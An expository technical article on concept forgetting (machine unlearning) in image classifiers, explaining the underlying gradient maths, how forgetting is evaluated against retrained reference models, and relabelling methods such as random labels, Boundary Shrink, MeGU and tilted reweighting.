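# Concept forgetting in trained neural networks: methods and how forgetting is evaluated

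## What it means for a trained classifier to forget a concept

Concept forgetting is the deliberate removal of a concept from a trained machine learning model. In most of the research, the model is a classifier, a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, and the concept is something like "cat", one person's face, or the gender of a job applicant. After the removal, the classifier should no longer recognise the concept, or no longer rely on it, and should otherwise perform about as well as before. The field is called machine unlearning, and its terminology varies between papers. *Concept Forgetting via Label Annealing* (Panda, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept forgetting" for removing an undesired concept from a classifier's predictions, while other papers use "class unlearning" or "feature unlearning" for closely related work.

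Much of the early interest in forgetting came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand the erasure of their data, and Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, give the example of a face service that deletes a person on request. Singh, Mazumder and Karim (2022), in *Attaining Class-Level Forgetting in Pretrained Model Using Few Samples*, address classes that may become restricted after training for privacy or ethical reasons, when the operator may have little usable data left. A model may also need to forget because its training data were flawed from the start. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models*, cite ImageNet Roulette, a project that exposed racist and misogynistic bias in trained models.

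The operator could train a new model on cleaned data. That is expensive for a large network and impossible once the data are gone, so researchers look for ways to edit the existing model.

### From image to label

A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $z = g(x)$, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The head is a single linear layer that turns this vector into one score per class:

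$$s = Wz + b$$

Each class has its own row of weights in $W$ and its own offset in $b$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

For example, a small model with three classes, cat, dog and truck, must forget "cat". Before forgetting, it gives a photograph of a cat scores of 3.81, 1.39 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 45, 4 and 1, which sum to 50, so the model's probabilities are 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck.

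A simple edit can change the classifier's answer. Subtracting 5 from the cat offset in the head changes the probabilities to roughly 0.06, 0.75 and 0.19, so the label is now "dog". The feature vector $z$ is unchanged. Whether this should count as forgetting depends on what the removal was meant to achieve, and much of the disagreement in the field is about cases like this.

### The training signal

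Training needs a number that tells how wrong a prediction is. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum_j t_j \log p_j$$

where $t$ is the target: a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the cat image with target (1, 0, 0) the loss is $-\log 0.90$, about 0.11. If the label attached to the image were "truck", the loss would be $-\log 0.02$, about 3.9.

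To reduce the loss, training needs its slope with respect to each score. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives $L = \log \sum_k e^{s_k} - \sum_j t_j s_j$. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $s_j$ is $p_j$ again, and the derivative of the remaining sum is $t_j$. As the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* puts it, the gradient is prediction minus observation:

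$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j - t_j$$

For the cat image with its true label, the gradient is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02). Training steps go against the gradient, so the next step raises the cat score slightly and lowers the other two. The numbers are small because the prediction is already nearly right, which is why further training on correct labels barely changes a confident model. If the target is changed to "dog", the gradient for the same image and weights becomes (0.90, −0.92, 0.02), so the next step strongly lowers the cat score and raises the dog score.

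The chain rule carries the gradient from the scores back through the network. In the head, the gradient for the weight row of class $j$ is $(p_j - t_j)z$, and the gradient passed back to the extractor is $W^\top(p - t)$. Many forgetting methods differ mainly in their choice of $t$, in whether they step down the gradient or up it, and in which weights they update. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has finished its original training, usually done briefly and with small steps.

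### The data and the standard of comparison

A forgetting method starts from a trained model and two sets of training data. The forget set, $D_f$, contains the examples supplied as instances of the concept. The retain set, $D_r$, contains the training examples on which the model should keep its performance. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images divided equally among ten classes, so a request to forget "cat" puts 5,000 images in the forget set and 45,000 in the retain set.

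Researchers usually compare a model that has undergone forgetting with the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, report that the literature widely regards this reference as the gold standard. Forgetting methods are meant to avoid retraining, but researchers retrain in experiments to measure how close a method comes to the reference. Because training involves chance (random starting weights, random order of examples), different runs produce different retrained references, and a careful comparison uses several.

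### What can count as a concept

In the simplest case, the concept is one of the classes, such as "cat". Most experiments use this case because the labels identify the forget set exactly and it is easy to count how often the model still predicts "cat".

A concept can also be broader or narrower than any of the model's classes. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are grouped into broader categories. Someone might provide images of boys and girls when the concept to remove is "people", or might need to remove "boy" and "girl" from a model whose only relevant label is "people".

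An attribute is a property of the input that has no output label of its own but still affects the model's predictions. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) describe a recruiting model that favoured men because its training data were mostly about men. Removing explicit mentions of gender did not fix it, since other details, such as attendance at an all-women college, carried the same information. Xu and Strohmer suggest picturing the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each property. Forgetting a class or a person means removing the contribution of some rows, while forgetting an attribute means removing the influence of a column, including whatever the other columns reveal about it.

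### Two aims, and why they need different tests

People who ask for a concept to be forgotten may want the model to behave as if the concept had never been in its training data (the retraining aim), or they may want its predictions to be independent of the concept (the independence aim). A model can meet one of these aims while clearly failing the other.

Under the retraining aim, the test for forgetting is to compare the model with a reference retrained without the concept. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 without any automobiles and found that it tended to label pictures of automobiles "truck". *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (2024) similarly reports that a model retrained without dogs labels many dog images "cat", "horse" or "deer". So a model that has properly forgotten a class should still favor some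 labels over others when shown that class.

As a first estimate, the three-class model should output 0.80 for dog and 0.20 for truck on the cat image after forgetting cats. These figures come from deleting the cat probability and rescaling the other two to sum to 1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained models favour the similar class even more than this rescaling predicts, so the right figure for dog is probably above 0.80. A model that outputs 0.50 dog and 0.50 truck never answers "cat", so it would get a perfect score on a count of cat labels. It would also satisfy the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, under which the old mapping from the forgotten inputs to their labels must no longer hold. But it fails the retraining aim, because a network trained only on dogs and trucks would hardly split its probability evenly on a cat image. An observer who knows this can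 tell that somebody has tampered with the model.

In the recruiting example, the independence aim concerns the applicant's gender $Z$ and the model's decision $\hat{Y}$. Xu and Strohmer define forgetting here as statistical independence, meaning that the decision has the same distribution whatever the value of $Z$. Equivalently, the mutual information $I(\hat{Y};Z)$, which measures how much the decision reveals about gender, is zero. Suppose half the applicants are men and the model shortlists 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Someone who sees only the decisions can guess an applicant's gender correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%, and the mutual information is about 0.03 bits. Testing for independence means comparing the two shortlisting rates, which requires no retrained model.

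A retrained reference would be of little use, because every applicant has a gender and so there are no "gender examples" to leave out. A model trained only on the men's applications would be no fairer to women. The test must also include a check on usefulness, because a model that rejects everybody is perfectly independent of gender. Xu and Strohmer therefore also limit how far the loss on the original task may rise above the best achievable value.

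The independence test would require the cat model to label cat images "dog" and "truck" in the same proportions as it does all other images. The retrained reference labels most cats "dog", so a model that imitates it perfectly passes under the retraining aim but fails badly under the independence aim. The retraining aim is usually the more natural reading for a class that somebody wants deleted, and the independence aim for an attribute such as gender. The Label Annealing work has the independence aim. An earlier version of the paper, *Concept Forgetting Via Label Annealing* (2024), states the goal as making the model independent of the undesired concepts.

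Both readings have problems. Xu and Strohmer object that an outsider who has only the released model cannot verify that it meets the retraining aim, because the retrained model it should match is unknown. Cai and colleagues raise what seems a more serious problem. They found that a retrained model's features still separate the missing class from the others well enough for a newly trained classifier to recognise it. So retraining removes the influence of the cat photographs but does not make cats unrecognisable. The person who asked to be deleted from a face service may have wanted much more than that.

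### Accidental forgetting and deleted records

The phrase "concept forgetting" has an older use that is almost the reverse of the one above. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) used it for unintended damage. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text on 400 million pairs, on ten image classification tasks with six different methods. Before and after fine-tuning, they trained a new linear classifier on the model's frozen features (a linear probe) for datasets outside the fine-tuning task, and measured forgetting as the fall in its accuracy. For example, fine-tuning on satellite photographs improved accuracy on them but reduced it on nearly every other dataset.

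Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that this closely resembles catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose an old task while learning a new one. They kept a separate name because nobody can list everything a model like CLIP knew beforehand, so researchers can only test for particular losses. To reduce these losses, they added a penalty that keeps the features close to the original ones. Deliberate forgetting sometimes relies on the same tendency. Zhu and colleagues note that one common method fine-tunes the network on the remaining data in the hope that it will lose the unwanted class. In work on image generators, the term also refers to deliberate forgetting, but of the ability to produce certain images. *PECKER* (2026) applies it to generators that should no longer produce images of a given celebrity, or nudity, even when prompted to.

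Deleting single records is another related problem. It also uses a forget set, a retain set and a retrained reference, but success is judged differently. Suppose the owner of one cat photograph withdraws it from CIFAR-10. A model retrained on the other 4,999 cats will very likely still label that photograph "cat", so a correct label is not a sign of failure. If the request was to forget cats altogether, the same label means that the removal did not work. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that evaluations designed for random deletions have missed failures in class forgetting because they ignore how a model retrained without the class distributes its predictions.

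## Measuring forgetting from a model's predictions

Papers on class forgetting mostly report the same few numbers, which researchers can easily get from a model's outputs and time measurements, without looking inside the network. Readers can easily misinterpret these numbers.

### What the usual scores count

Forget accuracy is the share of the concept's examples that the model still labels as it did before anyone tried to make it forget. Retain accuracy is the share of the remaining examples that it labels correctly. Papers differ in which images they use. Gao and colleagues take both scores on test images. Zhu and colleagues take both on training images, as far as one can tell from their numbers, and add test accuracy, measured on unseen images of the surviving classes. (Their retrained reference for "automobile" gets 94.69% on the test images. A network that never answers "automobile"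 could not get above 90% if a tenth of those images were automobiles.)

Test accuracy needs to be measured separately because a network partly memorises its training images, so retain accuracy on them can understate the damage. When Zhu and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 network forget "automobile" by training it on randomly relabelled automobile images, its retain accuracy ended 1.86 points below the retrained reference and its test accuracy 3.46 points below. Both scores are also averages over classes, so they can hide a large loss in one class. If only trucks lost accuracy, a 20-point drop would lower the average over nine equally large classes by only 2.2 points.

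Forget accuracy counts how often the old label survives, and nothing about which labels replace it. To compare the whole output with the retrained reference, some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j},$$

where $p$ holds the edited model's probabilities and $q$ the reference's. It is zero when the two agree. Suppose a reference retrained without cats gives a cat photograph 0.85 for dog and 0.15 for truck. An edited model that outputs 0.80 and 0.20 has a divergence of about 0.01, and one that outputs 0.50 and 0.50 has a divergence of about 0.34. Both have a forget accuracy of zero.

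Membership inference uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. It works because networks tend to be more confident about images they trained on. Zhu and colleagues use a confidence-based test and report the percentage of forgotten images that it classifies as outside the training data. A high score is good, and the retrained reference for "automobile" scores 100. Other work reports how often the test is correct, so a good result is about 50%, which is chance. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes success in this second way for a method that deletes a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Comparing membership scores between papers therefore requires checking what each paper counts as a good score.

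People use forgetting methods instead of retraining to save run time. Reported run times depend on the hardware and normally cover only the final run, not the hours it took to find settings that worked.

### Working out the average gap

Zhu and colleagues combine four of these scores into one. The average gap is the mean absolute difference between a model's scores and those of the retrained reference:

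$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(|F-F^*| + |R-R^*| + |T-T^*| + |M-M^*|\big)$$

$F$ is forget accuracy, $R$ is retain accuracy, $T$ is test accuracy and $M$ is the membership score. Stars mark the values for the reference. Zhu and colleagues credit the measure to Jia and colleagues' *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023).

The table gives some of the paper's CIFAR-10 results for forgetting "automobile", taken from the 2024 version. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the automobile images. L1-sparse fine-tuning trains on the retain set with a penalty on the size of the weights. Boundary Shrink relabels each automobile image with a nearby wrong class. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on retained images and differ from them on forgotten ones.

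| Model | Forget (training images) | Retain (training images) | Test | Membership | Gap | Run time (retraining = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 99.51 | 94.69 | 100.00 | – | 100 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 1.07 | 98.62 | 92.36 | 100.00 | 1.07 | 10 |
| Random labels | 4.13 | 97.65 | 91.23 | 100.00 | 2.36 | 11 |
| L1-sparse fine-tuning | 0.00 | 94.20 | 89.77 | 100.00 | 2.56 | 10 |
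| Gradient ascent | 0.49 | 95.24 | 88.17 | 99.78 | 2.88 | 0.6 |
| Boundary Shrink | 25.04 | 87.94 | 80.90 | 88.67 | 15.43 | 2 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 12.92 | 12.92 | 0.00 | 67.09 | 7 |

For fine-tuning, the four differences are 1.07, 0.89, 2.33 and 0, which sum to 4.29 and give an average gap of 1.07. That this equals the forget accuracy is a coincidence. For random labels, the differences are 4.13, 1.86, 3.46 and 0, which sum to 9.45 and give an average gap of 2.36. An unedited network would have a gap of roughly 50, because it would be almost 100 points off on both forget accuracy and membership and close to the reference on the other two.

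The average can hide a score that matters to whoever asked for the removal. Random labelling has a slightly better gap than L1-sparse fine-tuning, even though the network still recognised about one automobile in 24 after random labelling and none after L1-sparse fine-tuning. A model that matched the reference on every other score but still recognised 10% of automobiles would have a gap of only 2.5. A similar result would be poor for someone who wants their face removed from a recognition service, despite the small gap.

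The four scores also overlap. Retain and test accuracy usually fall together, and a model that no longer labels automobiles "automobile" will normally also get a membership score near 100. So the gap is closer to an average of two measurements, each counted twice, than of four separate ones.

Because the gap uses absolute values, it also penalizes a model for outperforming the reference. When Zhu and colleagues used SCRUB to forget "boy" and "girl" on CIFAR-100, the network matched the reference on forgetting and membership, and beat it on retain accuracy (99.98 versus 97.85) and test accuracy (76.75 versus 76.03). The resulting gap of 0.71 comes entirely from these two improvements. Most operators would hardly consider higher test accuracy an error, though the penalty makes some sense if the aim is to imitate a retrained model.

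### The reference as a target

When the forgotten concept is a single class, the target for forget accuracy is zero, because a network retrained without automobiles never learns to predict "automobile". The target can be much higher when the model's labels are broader than the concept. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the network sorts images into five groups, one of which contains both automobiles and trucks. A network retrained without automobiles still puts 87.76% of them in the right group, presumably because it has learned from the trucks. Forcing that number to zero would make the edited model behave quite unlike one that had never trained on automobiles.

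Retrained references differ from run to run, so a single one is a noisy standard. Zhu and colleagues repeated the forgetting methods and reported standard deviations for them, but not for the retrained reference. Over several runs, fine-tuning had a mean gap of 1.96 (standard deviation 0.89) and random labels had a mean gap of 1.54 (standard deviation 0.82). This reverses their order in the table, but the difference is only about half of either standard deviation. Most of the change comes from forget accuracy, which averaged 4.66% for fine-tuning, compared with 1.07% in the single run.

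It is harder to say how much the reference itself varies. Gao and colleagues report a retain accuracy of 94.74% on test images for retrained CIFAR-10 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.53 points, but that deviation includes both chance and differences between the ten classes they removed in turn. Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2025), in *MPRU*, trained networks from ten random seeds, with and without each class, to test a filter that changes only a model's output probabilities. In their class-by-class figures for CIFAR-10, the filtered model's retain accuracy is always within 1.4 points of the retrained model's, but the largest difference they mention is 3.64 points, presumably from an individual run. The filtered model was always within 1.36 points of the original network it was built on, so a good part of the 3.64 probably reflects ordinary variation between separately trained networks.

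Random variation of half a point in the reference model's test accuracy can move every method's gap by about 0.12. This matters little when comparing gaps of 2 and 15, but it matters when a paper claims to win by a few tenths. It would help to also report the gap between two retrained reference models, since a forgetting method shouldn't be expected to do better than that.

### The same method at 13% and at 91%

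In the table, SCRUB has a retain accuracy of 12.92%. Guessing among the nine remaining classes would give about 11%, so the network has lost almost everything it learned. Its forget accuracy is zero, but that figure alone can't show whether a network has forgotten one class or nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues also ran SCRUB on CIFAR-10 and got a forget accuracy of zero with a retain accuracy of 91.37%.

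Both groups used ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and both removed one class. Several other things differed:

- Zhu and colleagues removed "automobile", while Gao and colleagues removed each of the ten classes in turn and averaged the results.
- The 12.92% is for training images and the 91.37% for test images. This cannot explain the discrepancy, because Zhu and colleagues' network also got 12.92% on test images.
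- Zhu and colleagues ran SCRUB for ten epochs (passes through the data), and Gao and colleagues for three.
- Gao and colleagues chose a learning rate for each dataset, with a value on CIFAR-10 a tenth of the one on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues say that they took such settings from earlier papers.

Zhu and colleagues' repeated runs gave 12.92% again, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so bad luck in a single run does not explain the result either. SCRUB also does not always ruin the network in their experiments, since the CIFAR-100 result was 99.98%. Most likely, the settings were too aggressive for CIFAR-10 and training collapsed, but nobody has varied them one at a time to confirm this. Even in Gao and colleagues' gentler version, SCRUB's retain accuracy varied more from class to class than that of any other method they tested in this setting.

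Plain fine-tuning on the retain set shows a similar dependence, this time in how much the network forgets. Zhu and colleagues measured a forget accuracy of 1.07% after ten epochs in the single run. Gao and colleagues measured 47.67% on test images after three epochs with a small learning rate, with a standard deviation of 29 points across classes. A result in a comparison table depends on both the algorithm and the effort put into tuning it, and authors usually have more reason to tune their own method than its competitors.

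### Whether membership inference belongs here

Zhu and colleagues give membership inference a quarter of the weight in their gap, but Gao and colleagues deliberately omit it. They accept that the test is useful for individuals who want their data excluded from training, but call it irrelevant to their own question of whether somebody can retrieve a forgotten class.

The table supports them for the ordinary confidence-based test. Random labelling left the network recognising 4.13% of the automobiles but still scored a perfect 100. Boundary Shrink left it recognising a quarter of them and scored 88.67. SCRUB's score of 0 is even stranger, because its network recognised no automobiles. A membership test relies on a model responding differently to its training images than to other images. This network's accuracy was equally low on both, so the test probably had no difference to detect. The arbitrary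 zero still contributes 25 of the 67.09 points in SCRUB's gap.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny concludes instead that class forgetting needs a better membership test. The usual tests focus on the probability of the forgotten class. The thesis proposes MIA-NN, which uses the probabilities of neighbouring classes and so could expose the cat model that splits its output evenly between dog and truck. It finds existing methods vulnerable to MIA-NN. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network towards an estimate of the retrained model's probabilities brought its MIA-NN result 46% closer to that of a retrained model than the best earlier method did.

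This seems to be an improvement for anyone who wants to match a retrained model, and a good reason to distrust a forget accuracy of zero. But it does not answer Gao and colleagues' objection, because a network could reproduce the retrained model's probabilities exactly and still contain everything it had learned about cats.

### A filter with nearly the same scores

Peng and colleagues' MPRU is an example of this possibility, because it leaves the network unchanged. Its filter converts the network's output probabilities into probabilities for the remaining classes.

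To prepare it, the operator runs images of the forgotten class through the network and averages the outputs into a vector $m$. For a new image with output $c$, the filter removes the part of $c$ that points in the direction of $m$:

$$c' = c - \frac{c \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\, m$$

Let $a$ be the forgotten class's probability in $c$, and $b$ its entry in $c'$. Let $q$ be the other probabilities in $c$, rescaled to sum to 1, and let $r$ be the proportions in which the network typically divides its remaining probability on images of the forgotten class. The filter's output is then a weighted average of $r$ and $q$:

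$$p = \frac{a\,r + (1-b)\,q}{a + 1 - b}$$

An image that strongly resembles the forgotten class has a large $a$, so the typical pattern $r$ counts for more. (Peng and colleagues' formula takes $r$ from $m$ after the projection, but projecting $m$ in this way leaves zero, so $r$ has to come from $m$ itself for the method to work.)

The three-class network from before gives a cat photograph 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck. If this is also its average output on cats, the projection leaves nothing, so $b = 0$. Both $q$ and $r$ are then 0.80 for dog and 0.20 for truck, and the filter outputs these values. In this case, filtering is equivalent to deleting the cat probability and rescaling the rest.

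Forget accuracy is always zero because the filtered output does not include the forgotten label. When Peng and colleagues removed "cat" from CIFAR-10, retain accuracy on test images was 95.07% for the filter, 94.29% for the retrained network and 94.09% for the original. The filter had higher retain accuracy than retraining for each of the ten classes. On cat images, the KL divergence between the filter and the retrained network was 0.72, compared with 10.8 between the original and the retrained network. The filter took about 0.009 seconds, while retraining took 200 seconds. It also worked on a model built from decision trees, since it needs only output probabilities.

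Peng and colleagues suggest that the filter can beat retraining because it still uses what the network learned from the forgotten class to refine its other predictions. That may well be right, but it would mean the filter fails the retraining aim, which requires removing the influence of the cat photographs.

Because a divergence of 0.72 remains, a sensitive test of the outputs might still distinguish the filter from a retrained network. The test would not reveal that the weights were unchanged, because an engineer could train a network to output the same probabilities as the filter, and every score computed from predictions would then be the same for both. Finding out what the network still contains requires access to its internals, for instance to train a linear probe on its features. Users may never notice the difference if a company keeps the model on its server and filters every answer,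 but anyone who receives the weights can leave out the filter and immediately recover the cat labels.

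## Relabelling the examples to be forgotten

In relabelling, the operator gives the images of the concept new labels and briefly trains the network on them. This changes the network's weights, so the forgetting doesn't depend on a filter that someone could leave out. Because relabelling uses the same loss and software as ordinary training, it is one of the easiest forgetting methods to try, and more elaborate methods such as *SalUn* (2023) include it as a step. The hardest part is choosing the new labels.

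### The procedure and its loss

To forget "cat" on CIFAR-10, the operator would:

1. collect the forget set, here the 5,000 cat images;
2. give each image a new target, which can be a wrong label such as "truck" or a set of probabilities in which "cat" gets zero;
3. add retained images with their correct labels, either all 45,000 or a sample;
4. fine-tune the original network on the mixture;
5. stop once the network has ceased to answer "cat", and check its accuracy on the other classes.

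(Label Annealing, a method for removing attributes, relabels all the samples instead.) For random labels, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the loss as

$$L_{RL} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} \ell(f(x), \tilde y) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} \ell(f(x), y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f(x)$ is the network's output, $y$ is the true label and $\tilde y$ is a wrong label, drawn with equal probability from the other classes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retained images count.

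Each sum is divided by the size of its own set, so with $\lambda = 1$ the 5,000 cats have the same total weight as the 45,000 other images, and one cat image counts nine times as much as one retained image. Setting $\lambda = 9$ weights every image equally, as if they were all pooled into a single dataset. Some methods leave out the retain term. *BARRIER* (2026) replaces it with a protection term that uses the retained images only once, before fine-tuning starts.

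The retain term does little at first, because its gradient is close to zero for images the network already classifies confidently. The gradient grows only after the wrong labels have begun to do damage, so the term corrects damage more than it prevents it.

The loss on the forget set gives a rough guide to when to stop training. Random labels follow no pattern, so unless the network memorises individual images, the best it can do is give every wrong class the same probability. With $K$ classes the loss is then $\log(K-1)$, about 2.20 on CIFAR-10. If the forget loss falls well below that, the network has started to memorise the labels of individual images.

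*Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) draws the new labels from all classes, including the true one. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the cat images would therefore still be labelled "cat" in the new training data, which is undesirable when the goal is to forget cats.

### How random labels entered the field

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, begin with a hypothetical demand that handwritten-digit recognition systems stop returning "9". The systems comply by giving every image of a nine a random answer between 0 and 8. The paper asks whether this is enough, since a system may still contain information about nines and only suppress it in the output. Its own method adds noise to the weights and uses random labels only as a baseline, though later papers often credit it with the random-label method.

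Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed relabelling as a method of forgetting. They replaced every label in the class to be forgotten with a random wrong one and trained on the modified dataset for a few epochs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forgotten class was very low within two epochs and almost zero after five. When they instead removed the class and continued training on the remaining data, the network still classified about 40% of the removed class's images correctly after ten epochs. Accuracy on the other classes stayed high with both methods.

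Graves and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the digit 3 from a network that had forgotten it, by adjusting an input until the network classified it as a 3. Relabelling made the reconstructions useless almost immediately, though they judged this only by eye. They caution that a failed attack does not measure how much information the network has kept.

The paper's title has caused some confusion about what "Amnesiac" refers to. Graves and colleagues call relabelling "Unlearning" and use "Amnesiac Unlearning" for a different method, in which the operator stores the weight updates from every training batch that contained sensitive data and later subtracts them. But *Forget or Fine-tune?* calls random labelling the "Amnesiac paradigm", so a row marked "Amnesiac" in a results table could refer to either method.

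### What a random label teaches

Suppose the cat photograph from the three-class example gets the new label "truck", so the target is (0, 0, 1). A training step pushes the scores for cat, dog and truck in proportion to target minus prediction:

$$(0, 0, 1) - (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) = (-0.90,\; -0.08,\; +0.98)$$

The cat score falls and the truck score rises. The dog score also falls a little, although a dog is the more sensible answer. If the label is "dog", the push is (−0.90, +0.92, −0.02). Random relabelling uses each of the two labels for about half of the cats, and the average push is

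$$(-0.90,\; +0.42,\; +0.48)$$

A single target of (0, 0.5, 0.5) would give the same push. As long as the network cannot predict a photograph's random label from the image, the pushes balance only when the output equals the average target, so training settles at an even split between dog and truck. Spreading the target evenly over the wrong classes from the start has the same effect with less noise.

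A model retrained without cats would label most cat images "dog", so if a model's predictions are split evenly among the classes for image after image of cats, an observer can tell that cats were removed. For a face recognition service, this could disclose that a particular person was once in the database and asked to be removed.

### The nearest wrong class

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary Unlearning*, noticed that a retrained network sends most forgotten images to a few specific classes. Their method Boundary Shrink looks for the closest wrong class, one image at a time. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the weights, and moves every pixel a fixed distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss on the true label:

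$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The original network assigns the altered image $x'$ to a neighbouring class, and the operator gives that class's label to the unaltered image $x$. For the cat photograph, the new label would probably be "dog". The operator then fine-tunes the network on the forget set alone ($\lambda = 0$) for ten epochs at a very small learning rate.

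On CIFAR-10, the network still recognised 10.40% of the training images in the forgotten class after training with random labels, and 5.94% after Boundary Shrink. Accuracy on test images of the other classes fell from 84.83% to 81.81% with random labels and to 83.13% with Boundary Shrink. With photographs of ten celebrities, the share of training images still recognised was 4.29% with random labels and 1.54% with Boundary Shrink. The nearest wrong class therefore seems to be a better replacement label than a random one, but the margins are small and Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs.

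Other groups got quite different results. Zhu and colleagues found that a network still classified 25% of the automobiles correctly after Boundary Shrink. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested Boundary Unlearning, forget accuracy was zero, but retain accuracy was only 87.68%, compared with 94.83% for retraining. As with SCRUB, the results probably depend as much on the settings as on the underlying idea.

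Searching for neighbours takes time, and Boundary Shrink was only 4.8 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues also propose Boundary Expanding, which was 29.7 times faster. It adds an eleventh class to the head, labels all the forgotten images with it rather than with a wrong real class, fine-tunes the network, and then deletes the extra class. The network still classified 8.96% of the forgotten training images correctly.

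*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) builds on Boundary Shrink and lets the operator choose the wrong class towards which the forgotten images are steered. It also notes that requiring the network to misclassify these images departs slightly from the standard definition of unlearning. This departure matters most when the labels are broader than the concept. For example, a network retrained without automobiles still puts most of them in the group they share with trucks, which is correct, but training on wrong labels would teach the edited network to misclassify them.

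### Labels that are similar, but not too similar

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MeGU* against relabelling examples with the nearest class. They say that if the new label is too close to the old one, the network can keep the features the two classes share, and forgetting will be incomplete. They add that a label that is too distant may cause the network to overfit or its features to collapse.

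To find something in between, MeGU uses a multimodal language model (one that accepts both pictures and text). It gives the model ten images from each class and prompts it to answer true or false to whether each image shows a given other class. The model's average confidence in "true" is the similarity score for that pair of classes. For each image to be forgotten, MeGU takes the classifier's probabilities, sets the true class to zero, multiplies by the table of similarities and ranks the classes. The new label is the class 30% of the way down the ranking, which is the third of ten on CIFAR-10 and the thirtieth of a hundred on CIFAR-100. MeGU also adds two noise patterns to the image, one to strengthen features of the new class and one to disrupt those of the old.

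The choice of labels affected forgetting when Wang and colleagues removed "rocket" from a CIFAR-100 network. With the similarity-based labels, accuracy on rockets fell to zero and retain accuracy was 75.75%. With random labels, accuracy on rockets was still 56.51%, and retain accuracy was 76.24%. With the similarity-based labels but no noise patterns, accuracy on rockets was 3.32%.

In the main comparison, however, the Amnesiac baseline also reached zero accuracy on rockets, with a retain accuracy of 73.59%. If that baseline is the relabelling method, random labels can remove the class, and the ablation shows only that they work badly inside MeGU, where the noise has to match the label. The 56.51% figure also appears for a second, quite different network, which may be a copying error.

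Choosing labels from further down the ranking may well help to separate the forgotten images from their old class. But a retrained network tends to assign those images to the most similar classes, so an operator who wants to imitate retraining has reason to choose labels from the top.

### Training towards the retrained model's output

Instead of a single wrong label, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use an estimate of the retrained model's whole output as the target. They first delete the forgotten class $f$ from the original probabilities and rescale the rest:

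$$\tilde p_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_f}, \qquad j \neq f$$

For the cat photograph this gives the familiar 0.80 for dog and 0.20 for truck. But retrained models lean further towards similar classes, so the second step tilts the distribution with a similarity score $s_j$ for each remaining class:

$$q_j = \frac{\tilde p_j\, e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_{k \neq f} \tilde p_k\, e^{\beta s_k}}$$

The scores come from the head, which has a row of weights for each class. Rows that point in similar directions respond to similar features. The method compresses each row to 32 numbers, compares the directions of the compressed rows, and scales the results so that they sum to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strong the tilt is.

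Suppose dog scores 0.52 and truck 0.48, and $\beta$ is 10, the value used in the paper's main experiments. Dog then gains a factor of $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$ relative to truck, and the target becomes 0.86 for dog and 0.14 for truck. The push on the scores is (−0.90, +0.78, +0.12), which leads to the answer a retrained model would probably give. The operator fine-tunes on these targets together with correctly labelled retained images. The method is now called tilted reweighting (TREW), though Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny calls it TRW in the thesis.

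The formula is exponential because it makes the smallest possible change to $\tilde p$. Among all distributions that exclude "cat" and have a given average similarity $c$, it gives the one with the lowest KL divergence from $\tilde p$. Minimising $\sum_j q_j \log(q_j/\tilde p_j)$ subject to $\sum_j q_j s_j = c$ gives $\log(q_j/\tilde p_j) = \beta s_j + \text{constant}$, which is the formula above.

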